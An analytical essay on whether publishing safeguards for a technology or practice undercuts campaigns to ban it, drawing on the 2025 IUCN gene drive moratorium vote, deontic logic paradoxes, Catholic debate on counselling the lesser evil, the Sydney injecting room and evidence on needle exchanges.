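# Does publishing safeguards for a technology undercut the call to ban it?

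## Calling for a ban while publishing rules for safer use

People who want to stop a technology or practice sometimes also publish advice on how to handle it if it goes ahead. A health ministry may keep heroin illegal while paying for clean needles. Scientists may ask for a halt to a line of research and also write safety rules for the laboratories that carry on. Critics argue that such advice makes a ban seem unnecessary, because rules make an activity look acceptable or at least under control. Defenders reply that bans often fail and that people need protection when they do. The dispute has come up in drug policy, arms control and biotechnology, and more recently over artificial intelligence.

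In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a body of governments, public agencies and non-governmental groups, met in Abu Dhabi and voted on a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. One worry was the gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring and so can spread through a wild population. Guidance on assessing such releases already existed, and the draft motion itself, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, said that international guidance documents "already provide a framework for assessing and managing potential risks". According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025), members adopted a policy of case-by-case assessment on one day and narrowly rejected the moratorium on the next. The result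 raises the question of whether the guidance lost the moratorium its majority, and campaigners in many fields face some version of that question.

### Prohibition, moratorium, harm reduction and fallback guidance

A prohibition is a rule that stops an activity unconditionally. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt meant to last until a set date, until a condition is met or until a later decision. "Ban" is the everyday word for either. The IUCN draft was a moratorium, because it would have lasted until the union's congress formally voted otherwise. Dana Perls of the environmental network Friends of the Earth, whom Grist interviewed about the vote, wanted a halt with conditions: no releases until precautionary regulations, robust risk assessments and the consent of Indigenous peoples were in place. Some supporters mainly wanted time. An ethics working group argued, in a statement on the website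 of UICN France (2025), the union's French committee, that conservationists needed time for a thorough discussion.

Harm reduction, a term from drug policy, means making an activity less dangerous without requiring people to give it up. The International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010) describes policies for people "unable or unwilling to stop" using drugs, and presents them as a complement to efforts to reduce drug use. It also lists the criminalisation of drug use among the policies that create harm. Harm Reduction International's newer definition, also titled *What is Harm Reduction?*, goes further and counts the damage from drug laws among the harms to minimise. Someone can therefore practise harm reduction while opposing drug prohibition.

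Fallback guidance is narrower. It consists of safeguards for an activity that are published or backed by people who want that activity stopped, though its content may be identical to that of a harm reduction leaflet. The sponsors of the IUCN moratorium took something close to this position. In their explanatory note to IUCN's *A moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), they called case-by-case assessment valuable where feasible and proposed the moratorium as a complement to it, for releases that such assessment could not handle.

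### What it means to undercut a ban

Undercutting a prohibition or moratorium means making it less likely, narrower, later or easier to abandon than it would otherwise have been. These effects can occur separately, and some are easier to notice than others.

Publishing guidance could make a ban less likely to pass, and this effect is the hardest to see. If guidance cut a ban's chance of passing from 30 to 25 per cent, nobody would observe the drop, because the ban either passes or fails. If guidance led to a narrower ban, the gap would be visible in its terms, which might stop releases into the wild but exempt field trials that follow the guidance. Guidance could also delay a ban if officials decide to try the safeguards first and return to the ban only if the safeguards disappoint.

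The wording of a halt affects how easily governments can leave it. The preamble of the IUCN draft contained bracketed words, which members had yet to settle, that would have kept engineered organisms out of open environments only "until robust risk assessment frameworks are developed". With that wording, opponents of the halt can cite any new guidance document as grounds to declare the condition met. The operative clause left the end of the halt to a vote, which no publication can trigger by itself.

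Guidance may make a ban less likely and still prevent more harm than it causes. Judging whether publishing it was a mistake therefore requires an estimate of how likely the ban was without it.

### Five ways guidance could do damage

People may do more of an activity once safeguards have made it less dangerous, a response known as risk compensation. Suppose safeguards cut the harm per act by 40 per cent and people respond by doing 25 per cent more of it. Total harm falls to 75 per cent of its old level (0.6 × 1.25), but more users and suppliers now stand to lose from a ban. With a technology that nobody has yet deployed, the growth would show up in research and investment. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research warned in its *IUCN Policy on Synthetic Biology Position Paper* (2025) that a moratorium could discourage investment. By the same reasoning, settled rules could attract it.

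Publishing safeguards may reduce support for a ban, because people who hear about them may conclude that the problem is in hand. Researchers use the term "crowding out" when the offer of a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one. In a related process, legitimation, the activity comes to look acceptable or properly governed. Joann Sy, an adviser to the French pollinator group Pollinis, which sponsored the IUCN moratorium, described that fear in Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*, saying that once conservationists accept genetic engineering as a normal part of managing wild ecosystems, the ethos of conservation changes. Any loss of support is likely to be largest among people who have not made up their minds. When IUCN (2025) announced its new policy, it described most conservationists as having been unsure or undecided about the technology.

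Published safeguards can give governments a weaker rule to adopt in place of a ban. Governments have limited time and like compromises, so a minister can adopt a ready-made set of conditions, report that the government has acted and drop the proposed ban, even if public opinion hasn't changed. Such a swap was possible at the Abu Dhabi meeting. Members who discussed the policy and the moratorium together decided not to merge them, so delegates could vote for both. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *WCS Calls on IUCN Congress To Support Responsible Science Based Policy* (2025) nonetheless presented them as a choice and urged delegates to back the policy and reject the moratorium. The resolution that IUCN (2025) adopted also asks the union's officers to promote "additional precautionary safeguards" on releases of modified wild organisms, much the same releases that the moratorium would have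 stopped.

Campaigns for a ban depend on harm that people can see, and safeguards tend to deal with that harm first. The remaining harm may be just as serious but harder to see. The standard example is the 1963 treaty that moved most nuclear testing underground. Gene drives have not produced any visible harm for safeguards to remove. Sy told Truthdig that decision-makers often treat synthetic biology as a future issue because so little of it has reached large-scale use.

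Opponents of a ban can cite guidance as proof that the technology is already governed. The Outreach Network called the IUCN moratorium "redundant" because the proposed policy already supported governments in taking precautionary measures, and it described existing UN agreements as robust frameworks for assessing and regulating the technology. This tactic requires only a text with enough standing to quote, even if no one thinks the activity has become safer. A text endorsed by the ban's own supporters works better than one written by industry.

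### Three ways guidance could help

Guidance can protect people before a ban takes effect, or if the ban fails. The International Harm Reduction Association starts from the observation that many people keep using drugs despite the strongest efforts to prevent it, and it ranks keeping them alive as the most urgent priority. But guidance helps only if someone follows it. Safeguards that need a cooperative company or a working inspectorate may protect nobody in the places where a ban would fail.

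Guidance on using a technology safely can also show how far away safe use is. The UN guidance on gene drives, *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025), is a manual for assessors, but it also lists reasons why their work is difficult: the large areas and long periods involved, the variety of wild populations and habitats, the differences between behaviour in the laboratory and in the field, and the possibility that nobody could halt or reverse the spread. The moratorium's sponsors built their case from very similar points. But the same gaps in knowledge can also be used to argue against a ban. The Outreach Network objected that a draft of the IUCN policy treated them as a reason to prohibit, when they should have been a reason for more research. A list of difficulties therefore helps the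 case for a ban only if the author says what follows from it.

Finally, rules create institutions that a ban can later use. Regulation requires definitions, reporting duties and trained inspectors, and a ban requires most of the same things. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safe handling and movement of genetically modified organisms, regulates them without banning them. It also protects each country's right to set its own policy, and Truthdig reports that Peru relied on this right when it extended its national moratorium in 2021. But an agency whose staff and budget depend on licensing an activity has some reason to want it to continue.

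### Why the speaker changes the effect

Campaigners, governments, expert bodies and industry all publish safeguards. Readers judge a safeguard partly by why they think its author wrote it, so the same wording can have different effects depending on who publishes it.

Safety advice is most ambiguous when it comes from a campaigner. A reader who knows that the campaigner wants the activity stopped may treat the safeguards as an admission that it can be done safely. Another reader may trust the campaigner's account of the dangers more because it comes with practical detail. A government could forbid the activity, so when officials publish conditions for doing it, people will naturally infer that anyone who meets the conditions may do it, unless the law plainly says otherwise.

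Companies have an obvious interest in continuing the activity, so audiences can discount their promises. Companies also control the activity, so a safeguard they adopt can take effect at once, without a law. That makes industry guidance a plausible substitute for regulation to a government that would rather not legislate.

Expert bodies usually try to stay neutral, but this is difficult once others begin to quote their texts. The abstract of the *Guidance Framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* contains a disclaimer that the document does not represent the views of the World Health Organization (WHO), which co-commissioned it, or recommend what to do. FNIH, the other commissioning body, nevertheless announced it in *WHO issues new guidance for research on genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) as new WHO guidance that "sets essential standards", and the IUCN draft also refers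 to it as the WHO's. The IUCN policy similarly warns readers not to interpret it as supporting or opposing synthetic biology, but supporters and critics of the technology both took its adoption as encouragement. Target Malaria, a project developing gene drive mosquitoes, welcomed it as a signal of "the importance of ongoing research", while the campaign group Beyond GM, writing in GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), criticised it as "a global green light".

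Supporters and critics of a technology often draft guidance together. Critics who take part gain influence over the content but lose some control over how others use their participation. The group that drafted the UN gene drive guidance had 30 members. Governments nominated 21, and the other nine came from observers, including an industry coalition and critics of the technology such as Third World Network. That organisation has since expressed doubt that the guidance fits the precautionary approach, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection. Its nominee is still named in the acknowledgements, which supporters of gene drives can cite as a sign of broad agreement.

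### What evidence can test the claims

Each kind of damage needs a different test. If safeguards increase an activity, counts of users or acts should rise, and researchers can compare places that introduced the safeguards early with places that introduced them late or never. Drug services suit this method because so many cities have tried them at different times. To test whether safeguards reduce support for a ban, researchers can randomly assign people to read about the ban alone or together with safeguards, then measure how many still favour it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but reading about a ban once in a survey is very different from hearing years of campaigning, and respondents are rarely the officials who decide.

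The best evidence on the adoption of a weaker rule is in negotiating records, which can show who backed the ban, what they were offered, and whether they changed position afterwards. Historians can trace the loss of visible harm by following press coverage, donations and protest before and after the safeguard took effect. Citation by opponents is the easiest to document and perhaps the easiest to overrate. A speech that quotes the guidance proves that an opponent found it useful, but not that any listener changed sides, and the speaker might have had another argument ready.

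None of the historical evidence shows what would have happened without the guidance, so it can't establish whether the guidance undercut the call for a ban. IUCN's own record shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. GMWatch's *The full spec on World Conservation Union's call for a GM moratorium* (2004) reproduces the announcement that members had approved a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms, with 84 state votes in favour and 48 against. In 2025, after specialised guidance had been published, the newer motion failed. The guidance may not be the reason, because the technology, the membership and the subject of the motion had also changed over those 21 years. The 2004 motion covered modified organisms in general. Governments had also rejected a gene drive moratorium at a UN meeting in 2016, as Scientific American reported in *Gene Drive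 Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*, eight years before the UN guidance on gene drives existed. Such a motion could therefore fail without that guidance. It is unclear whether the 2025 motion would have, because Truthdig reports that it failed by a single vote, and almost anything could have decided a vote that close.

Comparing many campaigns gives only limited evidence of whether publishing safeguards undercuts a ban, because campaigners are more likely to write fallback guidance when they expect to lose. Guidance would then be more common in failed campaigns even if it had no effect on them. A fair comparison needs campaigns with similar prospects, some that published safeguards and some that did not, and such pairs are scarce.

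Case histories can still rule out some ways that safeguards might undercut a ban. If use did not rise after the safeguards were introduced, risk compensation did not weaken the ban. If no government that had favoured a ban accepted the weaker rule, that rule did not replace the ban, even if campaigners feared at the time that it would.

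## When conditional advice is consistent with a ban, and when it is worth its cost

A campaigner who publishes fallback guidance tells people not to do something and, if they do it anyway, how to do it. These two instructions are consistent, though critics sometimes treat them as a contradiction. Logicians have had surprising trouble showing why they are consistent.

### Duties that start when someone breaks another duty

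Won (2021) defines a contrary-to-duty obligation as a conditional obligation that applies once someone has violated a primary one. Examples are "If you do not keep your promise, you ought to apologise" and the rule that a borrower who returns a library book late must pay a fine. The fine does not make lateness permissible, although some borrowers may treat it as a price.

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that ordinary formal logic mishandles such rules. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sets out the puzzle with a promise in place of Chisholm's own example. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see this friend on Saturdays. Four statements then seem true:

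1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep your promise, you do not apologise on Saturday.
3. If you do not keep your promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You do not keep your promise.

These four statements seem consistent, but they lead to a contradiction in Standard Deontic Logic, the textbook system for reasoning about "ought". The system has a single operator, O, meaning "it ought to be that". One of its rules is that if A ought to be, and "if A then B" ought to be, then B ought to be. By that rule, statements 1 and 2 imply a duty not to apologise. Statements 3 and 4 imply a duty to apologise by ordinary logic. These duties contradict each other because, under another axiom, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

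The four lines about the promise and the apology also describe a campaigner who wants a ban on gene drives and publishes monitoring rules. Keeping the promise corresponds to nobody releasing the organism, and apologizing corresponds to somebody monitoring its spread. The campaigner's position is coherent, so any logic that makes it inconsistent contains an error.

The quick repairs fail. Dropping the axiom against conflicting duties still leaves you obliged both to apologise and not to, and in systems of this family a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Another repair rewrites statement 3 so that the "ought" covers the whole conditional: it ought to be that, if you break your promise, you apologise. This removes the contradiction, but the new statement 3 follows automatically from statement 1, and so does "it ought to be that, if you break your promise, you burn down your friend's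 house", because in this system any such conditional holds when its first half describes something forbidden. On this reading a ban implies every piece of fallback advice, so a careful safety manual is no better justified than a reckless one.

The more promising repair makes "ought" a two-place operator, where O(B/A) means that B ought to be the case given A. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer write that the puzzle is important because people have taken it to show that logic needs such an operator. "Apologise, given a broken promise" then ranks only the situations in which the promise is already broken, so it cannot conflict with "do not apologise, given a kept promise". Carmo and Jones built a system on this idea in 2002, in which someone who has broken a promise ideally ought to have kept it and not apologised, actually ought to apologise, and has still violated the first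 duty.

One objection, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "ought" has the same meaning in both duties, which differ only in when they are in force. The duty to keep the promise lasts while you can still keep it, and the duty to apologise begins once it is settled that you won't. Saint Croix and Thomason think no definitive solution has emerged because the paradox combines several problems.

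A legislature may still be able to pass a ban after a particular laboratory or drug user has decided to go ahead. A campaigner can therefore ask the legislature for a ban and, at the same time, give safeguards to those who have already decided.

### Why "murder gently" does not permit murder

An apology is a separate act from the broken promise, whereas injecting with a clean needle is still injecting. Safeguards therefore look more like the puzzle that James Forrester published in 1984, in which the fallback act is itself a case of the forbidden one. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, gives the derivation:

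1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. It ought to be that, if Smith murders Jones, the murder is a gentle one.
3. So if Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
4. Smith does murder Jones.
5. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
6. Anyone who murders Jones gently murders Jones.
7. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

Line 7 contradicts line 1. It is also absurd, because advice about limiting a crime does not create a duty to commit it.

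The step from lines 5 and 6 to line 7 is suspect. It relies on the rule that if p implies q, a duty to bring about p implies a duty to bring about q. This works for many ordinary duties. For example, if you must post the letter today, you must post the letter. The rule fails here because line 5 holds only if we suppose that a murder is taking place, and line 7 drops that supposition. Forrester also suspected this rule. Joaquin argues that the mistake comes earlier in the argument, because "ought" applies to instructions and not to descriptions of what people do, and reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

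The two-place operator makes the error easy to see. Suppose O(B/A) means that B holds in the best situations where A holds. The best situations that contain a murder contain a gentle one, so "gently, given murder" is true. This implies only that the best situations containing a murder contain a murder, which is trivial. The best of all situations contain no murder, so the ban still holds.

Published safeguards are consistent with a ban if someone who follows them fully is still breaking the ban, as with fallback guidance. A licence ("you may do this provided that...") contradicts a ban even if it lists identical precautions, because someone who meets its conditions breaks no rule. Readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a consistent text, a danger that moral theologians argued about for centuries.

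### Advising someone who is set on doing wrong

Catholic moral theology calls this question "counselling the lesser evil". In *Counseling the lesser evil*, Pruss (2017) stresses that nobody in the debate thinks anyone may do the lesser evil. The debate is about whether someone else may steer a person towards it when that person is determined to do worse and cannot be talked out of it.

*On Counseling the Lesser Evil* (Flannery, 2011) traces the argument from two biblical stories. In one, ten captives about to be killed tell the bandit Ishmael about food they have hidden, and he spares them. Augustine, writing in about 420, considered a husband determined either to kill his adulterous wife or to remarry unlawfully. Augustine wrote that the husband should do neither, but that if he is going to do wrong, he should remarry rather than kill. Both sides of the later debate have cited the passage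 in their support.

Thomas Aquinas distinguished inducing a sin from making use of one that would happen anyway. He held that a person in need may borrow from a practising usurer (a lender who charges forbidden interest), but that nobody may deposit money with a usurer who has no other funds to lend, because the deposit makes the sin possible. The sixteenth-century cardinal Cajetan added that the adviser's words carry a condition, "if you will do it". He thought it was sometimes enough for the adviser to keep that condition in mind without saying it. This is risky when writing for the public, because readers may not know that the condition applies.

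Tomás Sánchez, a Spanish Jesuit, set stricter terms in a volume of his treatise on marriage published in 1605. The wrongdoer must already have decided to do wrong, because an adviser who persuades someone still undecided is responsible. The advice must also not move the harm to somebody else. If a man means to kill John, nobody may suggest cutting off Peter's arm instead, even though losing an arm is a smaller harm than death.

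Opinion moved in favour of such advice. Flannery reports a 1948 count of 48 authors from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, in which 13 approved of it, 23 approved with limits and 12 rejected it. Among 51 authors from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, 35 approved, 12 approved with limits and 4 rejected it. Ludwig Bender, one of those who rejected it, argued in 1931 that advice takes its moral character from the act it recommends, so advice to do evil is evil. Flannery answers that this holds when adviser and agent share a purpose, as a master and servant do, but that an adviser who only wants less harm has a different aim from the wrongdoer. The Church has never settled the matter.

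In a modern defence, Pruss argues that the adviser intends only that the wrongdoer come to prefer theft to murder. People who prefer one option to another usually stop considering the second, so the wrongdoer gives up the murder, and the adviser's plan succeeds even if no theft follows. Helen Watt objected in the comments that this preference alone won't divert anybody, since even good people agree that theft is better than murder. She argued that the wrongdoer has to plan to steal, so the adviser must intend that plan. Pruss, who admitted to little confidence in the argument, published a version of it the next year as *Counseling Lesser and Proportionate Evils* (2018).

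Pruss also warns that public advice of this kind is apt to encourage people who were not set on wrongdoing, and this point matters more for fallback guidance. Pruss thinks such advice should typically be private, so that the adviser can first find out whether the person can be dissuaded. Published guidance doesn't allow this, because it also reaches people who are wavering or had never thought of the activity, and the adviser cannot address only those who have already decided.

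### The Sydney injecting room

The question became practical in Sydney in 1999, when the Sisters of Charity agreed to run an 18-month trial of a room where people could inject illegal drugs under medical supervision. The New South Wales government had made the request to the Catholic order, which ran St Vincent's Hospital near the red-light district of Kings Cross. The order already had a needle exchange, which Murray (2024), in *A Theological Justification for the Provision of Medically Supervised Injecting Facilities*, dates to 1986. The exchange was illegal when it opened, and Murray found no record of any objection to it from within the Church.

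Cardinal Edward Clancy, the Archbishop of Sydney, referred the plan to the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office that rules on doctrine. On 28 October 1999 the order's president, Sister Annette Cunliffe, announced that the Vatican had found the plan "not acceptable" and that the health service "must withdraw from the program". According to the hospital service's chairman, the Vatican worried about the message the plan would send to people outside Australia, the message it would send about recreational drug use, and whether the room would work (*Vatican: Nuns and Heroin Don't Mix*, National Catholic Register, 1999). Cunliffe took these as practical concerns, not an objection in principle, but Clancy said the Vatican's letter had also called the plan morally unacceptable.

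Accounts of the episode often confuse this instruction with a later document. Christianity Today's *Church Opens Injecting Room in Sydney to Help People* (2001) reported that the Sisters withdrew after a decree that described such trials as "cooperation with grave evil". That phrase comes from a six-page ruling dated 9 August 2000, more than nine months after the withdrawal. The Vatican sent the ruling because the Sisters had resubmitted their case. It never published the full text, but the Sydney archdiocese let Murray read it, and the Sydney Morning Herald's *Vatican Bans All Heroin Trials* (2000) quoted it at length.

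In its ruling, the Congregation accepted much of the Sisters' argument. It found no "formal" cooperation, which means sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, because the room's aim was to preserve life. It did find "material" cooperation, which is practical help without a shared purpose, and called it "extremely proximate". It concluded that the expected benefits did not outweigh this closeness to drug abuse and the bad side effects that would follow. One was "scandal", the theological term for conduct that leads others into wrongdoing. The Congregation predicted that some people would mistake the Sisters' involvement for formal cooperation, and that the room would give the impression that the Church approved of drug use. According to Scoop's *Vatican Bans Catholic Workers From Controversial Australian Drug Program*, it also feared that drug use would become chronic when medical staff did not obstruct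 it and the law did not punish it.

In the ban debate, these would be fears that safeguards legitimize an activity and make it grow. The Vatican did not accuse the Sisters of contradicting themselves, and Cunliffe noted that the two sides agreed on moral principle. Murray replies that the Congregation weighed the scandal of taking part but ignored the scandal of standing aside while poor people died. Murray also points out that the Congregation objected that the benefits were uncertain, even though the proposal was for a trial that would test them.

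The case is only partly comparable to published advice. Running a room, with staff and equipment, is closer to drug use itself than printing a leaflet is, and St Vincent's kept its needle exchange. The Catholic withdrawal changed who ran the room and whose name stood behind it, but it did not stop the project. The University of New South Wales briefly took the project over and dropped it, and then the Uniting Church, a Protestant denomination, took it on, according to Christianity Today's *Australian Church Agrees to Run Controversial Room for Injecting Drugs* (1999). The room opened in May 2001 and became permanent in 2010.

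### How much of a ban's chance guidance may cost

The theologians' first condition was that the wrongdoer be determined to act, but a campaigner usually faces only a probability that the activity will go ahead. Let p be the chance of a ban if nobody publishes guidance, and q the chance if somebody does. Let r be the share of harm the guidance removes, which is the share it removes where people follow it times the share of the activity in which they follow it. Let g be the growth in the activity that the guidance causes. Set the harm of the unregulated activity at 1, and suppose for now that a ban removes all of it.

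Without guidance, expected harm is 1 − p. With guidance it is (1 − q)(1 + g)(1 − r). Publishing therefore lowers expected harm when

(1 − q)(1 + g)(1 − r) < 1 − p.

The numbers below are illustrations and do not estimate any real campaign.

| p | r | g | Harm without guidance | Break-even q | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | none | Publishing wins even if q falls to 0, since harm is then 0.80 |
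| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 | The ban's chance may fall by up to 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | about 0.053 | The ban's chance may roughly halve |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | about 0.139 | Publishing must make the ban more likely |
| any | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | p | Any loss of q is a net loss |

When g is zero, the largest drop in the ban's chance that guidance can offset is (1 − p) × r/(1 − r), or the whole of p if that is smaller. If r is greater than p, guidance lowers expected harm even if it reduces the ban's chance to zero. Guidance can therefore be worth publishing even if it greatly weakens a long-shot campaign, provided that the safeguards work. A campaign with an even chance has much more to lose. If guidance cut its chance from 0.50 to 0.25, expected harm would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, even with safeguards that remove a fifth of the harm.

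Whether a safeguard is worth publishing can depend on uptake. A safeguard that halves harm wherever people use it gives r = 0.20 if they use it in 40 per cent of cases, and r = 0.05 if they use it in 10 per cent. The first and third rows of the table could therefore describe the same leaflet with different uptake. If use of the technology also grows by 10 per cent, the third row becomes the fourth, where harm without a ban is 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, worse than with no guidance. Researchers have measured g mostly in drug services, and evidence on q comes largely from survey experiments on support for strong and weak measures.

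The two sides are arguing about different parts of the formula. A critic who says that guidance undercuts the ban is making a claim about q − p. A defender who says that the ban will fail anyway is making a claim about p, and usually assumes that r is fairly large. Both can be right. Campaigners are poorly placed to judge, since those who have spent years on a ban may overestimate p, and those who write safety manuals may overestimate r.

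### Where the formula misleads

Few bans remove all harm. If, say, 30 per cent of the harm continues illegally after a ban, it prevents less, so guidance can lower the ban's chance of passing by more and still be worth publishing. In the second row of the table, q could then fall to 0.30 instead of 0.375. If people who break the ban also follow the guidance, as drug users do when they use clean needles, q could fall to about 0.27.

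The case for publishing safeguards is weaker when the harm is irreversible. Suppose an activity carries a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident that nobody can undo, and safeguards cut this to 4 per cent, so that r = 0.20 for a single year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one accident falls only from about 92 to 87 per cent, so r is closer to 0.06. Safeguards that look strong from year to year mostly postpone such an accident, whereas a lasting ban prevents it. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a campaigner who thinks in decades, and with p = 0.10 it means q can fall only to about 0.045. Postponement still has value if people use the time to secure a ban or a better safeguard.

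The formula also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Guidance might protect the people who carry out an activity by moving the danger to their neighbours, and r would still show an improvement as long as the total fell. Sánchez would have rejected this in most cases, though he allowed a trifling loss to a rich man to spare a poor one a great injury. Growth raises a similar problem even when nobody intends to shift harm onto others. With r = 0.20 and g = 0.10, total harm falls to 0.88, but 0.08 of that comes from activity that would not have happened without the guidance, and some of the people it hurts would otherwise have been safe.

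## Whether safer-use services increase drug use or weaken drug prohibition

Opponents of needle exchanges often say that handing out needles sends the wrong message. This objection combines two claims. The first is that clean needles make injecting look safer and more normal, so more people inject, or people inject more often. The second is that a government that pays for needles will find it harder to justify punishing the people who use them, so support for the ban will weaken. The Vatican voiced fears of both kinds, about growing drug use and apparent approval of it, when it ruled on the Sydney injecting room that a Catholic order had hoped to run.

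The claims that safer-use services increase drug use and that they weaken prohibition need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. Health researchers have studied the effect on drug use for decades, and economists have had some sharp disputes about it. The best evidence on prohibition comes from places that kept drugs illegal while paying for these services, above all Switzerland.

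### What the services do

Syringe programmes began as a response to HIV, which spreads when people share needles. *A Systematic Review of Harm Reduction* (Ritter and Cameron, 2005) dates the first ones to Amsterdam in 1984 and Merseyside in 1986, and gives the reasoning of the time as being that HIV threatened the community more than injecting did. The programmes hand out sterile needles and collect used ones. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) cites a survey in which about four in five American programmes let clients take more needles than they brought in, although they are called exchanges. Nearly all of them also offer HIV testing and referrals to drug treatment. Brookings (2024) describes the philosophy behind such services as meeting people "where they are".

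Naloxone is a drug that reverses an opioid overdose if somebody else is there to give it. Some programmes give it to drug users and their families along with short training. Many US states have also passed naloxone access laws, which make it easier to get from a pharmacy.

A supervised consumption site is a room where people take drugs they bought elsewhere, using clean equipment, with staff present to give advice and respond to overdoses. Kimber, Palmateer and colleagues report in *Harm reduction among injecting drug users* that 59 European cities had such rooms in 2008.

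If protection leads people to take more risks, the effect should be largest for naloxone and supervised sites, because they reduce the immediate risk of death. Clean needles, by contrast, reduce the risk of infections that may not show for years, and they do nothing about overdose. Even naloxone protects only partly, since people who inject alone cannot revive themselves if they overdose.

### What the reviews found

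Ritter and Cameron sorted 1,361 research reports on injecting drug use and its harms. Half described the problem, and 344 of the 680 reports on interventions were about syringe programmes. They found substantial evidence that syringe programmes are effective and good value, but too little research on injecting rooms or overdose prevention to draw strong conclusions.

Kimber and colleagues applied a stricter test a few years later. They graded 23 existing reviews by quality and gave most weight to controlled trials, studies that followed the same people over time, and case-control studies. They judged the evidence sufficient that syringe programmes and consumption rooms reduce self-reported risky injecting. They called the evidence that syringe programmes reduce HIV only "tentative". For consumption rooms and take-home naloxone, they found too little evidence to say whether either lowers overdose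 deaths across a community.

*Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, a 2025 systematic review, includes a Massachusetts study of communities that trained people through naloxone programmes. Compared with communities that had no programme, overdose death rates were 27 per cent lower in those that had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 and 46 per cent lower in those that had trained more. The review also covers Chicago, where annual overdose deaths in the surrounding county rose 2.4-fold in the four years before a naloxone programme began in 2001, then fell by 30 per cent over three years. The Chicago figures are much weaker evidence because they have no comparison group.

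The evidence on supervised sites is less consistent. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, another 2025 review, found six studies, all from Canada. Two province-wide analyses found no significant link with overdose deaths, while studies of smaller areas had mixed results. In Toronto and Vancouver, death rates were lower within 500 metres of a site but not beyond. That is roughly what one would expect of a service people walk to, and it may explain why no significant link was found in Ontario, where the largest health district in the analysis covers more than 266,000 square kilometres.

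Most studies of safer-use services examine whether they reduce harm. Fewer examine whether they increase drug use, and advocates sometimes blur the two questions. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Syringe Distribution Programs Can Improve Public Health During the Opioid Overdose Crisis* (2021) cites three decades of research to counter the fear that syringe programmes encourage drug use or crime. The findings it lists are lower rates of HIV and hepatitis C, safer disposal of needles, more people in treatment and no increase in crime nearby, but the list does not include drug use itself.

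Packham's survey of earlier work cites reports by the US General Accounting Office in 1993 and the World Health Organization in 2004, neither of which linked needle exchanges to heavier drug use or to new users. *Can we prevent drug related deaths by training opioid users*, a 2009 article, describes a study in which participants used less heroin six months after naloxone training. Packham objects that the older exchange studies relied on small samples and drug users' own reports, and that many took their comparison groups from countries with different drug policies. They also predate the spread of fentanyl, an opioid that Packham describes as up to 50 times more potent than heroin.

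A fall in deaths also doesn't show whether drug use rose, because deaths depend on both how often people use drugs and how dangerous each use is. In the formula from the previous section, a death count measures (1 + g)(1 − r), where g is the growth in use and r is the share of harm that the service removes. The Massachusetts result suggests that any growth in use there was too small to cancel the protection, but use may still have grown.

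### Packham's comparison of American counties

The most serious evidence that services raise drug use comes from Packham. There was no official directory of American syringe exchanges, so Packham used programme histories, old coverage maps and direct enquiries to identify 86 that opened in 79 counties between 2009 and 2016. The analysis uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each outcome after an exchange opened with the change over the same years in counties that had none. This method gives the right answer only if both groups of counties would have followed the same trend had no exchange opened.

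New HIV diagnoses fell by 15.4 per cent in Packham's preferred estimate, about one case per county per year. The figure in the abstract is up to 18.2 per cent. But deaths involving opioids rose by 21.6 per cent, about three per county per year, and drug deaths of all kinds rose by 11.7 per cent. Emergency visits for opioids rose in states where exchanges opened, and arrests for opioid possession also rose.

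Packham suggests three ways an exchange might increase drug use. Free supplies make injecting cheaper. Users can meet other users there, and through them find new suppliers and stronger drugs. And people may take the opening as a sign that the local police will go easy on users. The third way is close to the critics' "message", although it concerns enforcement rather than morals.

The result held up under many checks. Before the exchanges opened, HIV and opioid deaths followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Packham ran 105 versions of the analysis with different samples, comparison groups and statistical forms. Opioid deaths rose in all of them, and the rise was significant at the 5 per cent level in 76. Comparing the 79 counties with their neighbours, or only with counties in states that allow exchanges, still gave increases of 14 to 23 per cent. Deaths from alcohol and traffic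 accidents did not change significantly, which is evidence against a general decline in these counties.

Still, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Given its standard error, the main estimate is consistent with an effect of anywhere from about 3 to about 40 per cent. The HIV result is shakier, because privacy rules hide roughly three-quarters of the yearly county figures, and Packham had to fill the gaps by asking states for their records and entering zero where they did not supply them. The paper's estimates of total deaths are also hard to reconcile. The introduction attributes 0.5 per cent of the national increase in opioid deaths to the new exchanges, while the conclusion gives a figure of more than 6,000 drug deaths. Four extra deaths a year in each of 79 counties would come to about 2,500 even if every exchange had been open for eight years.

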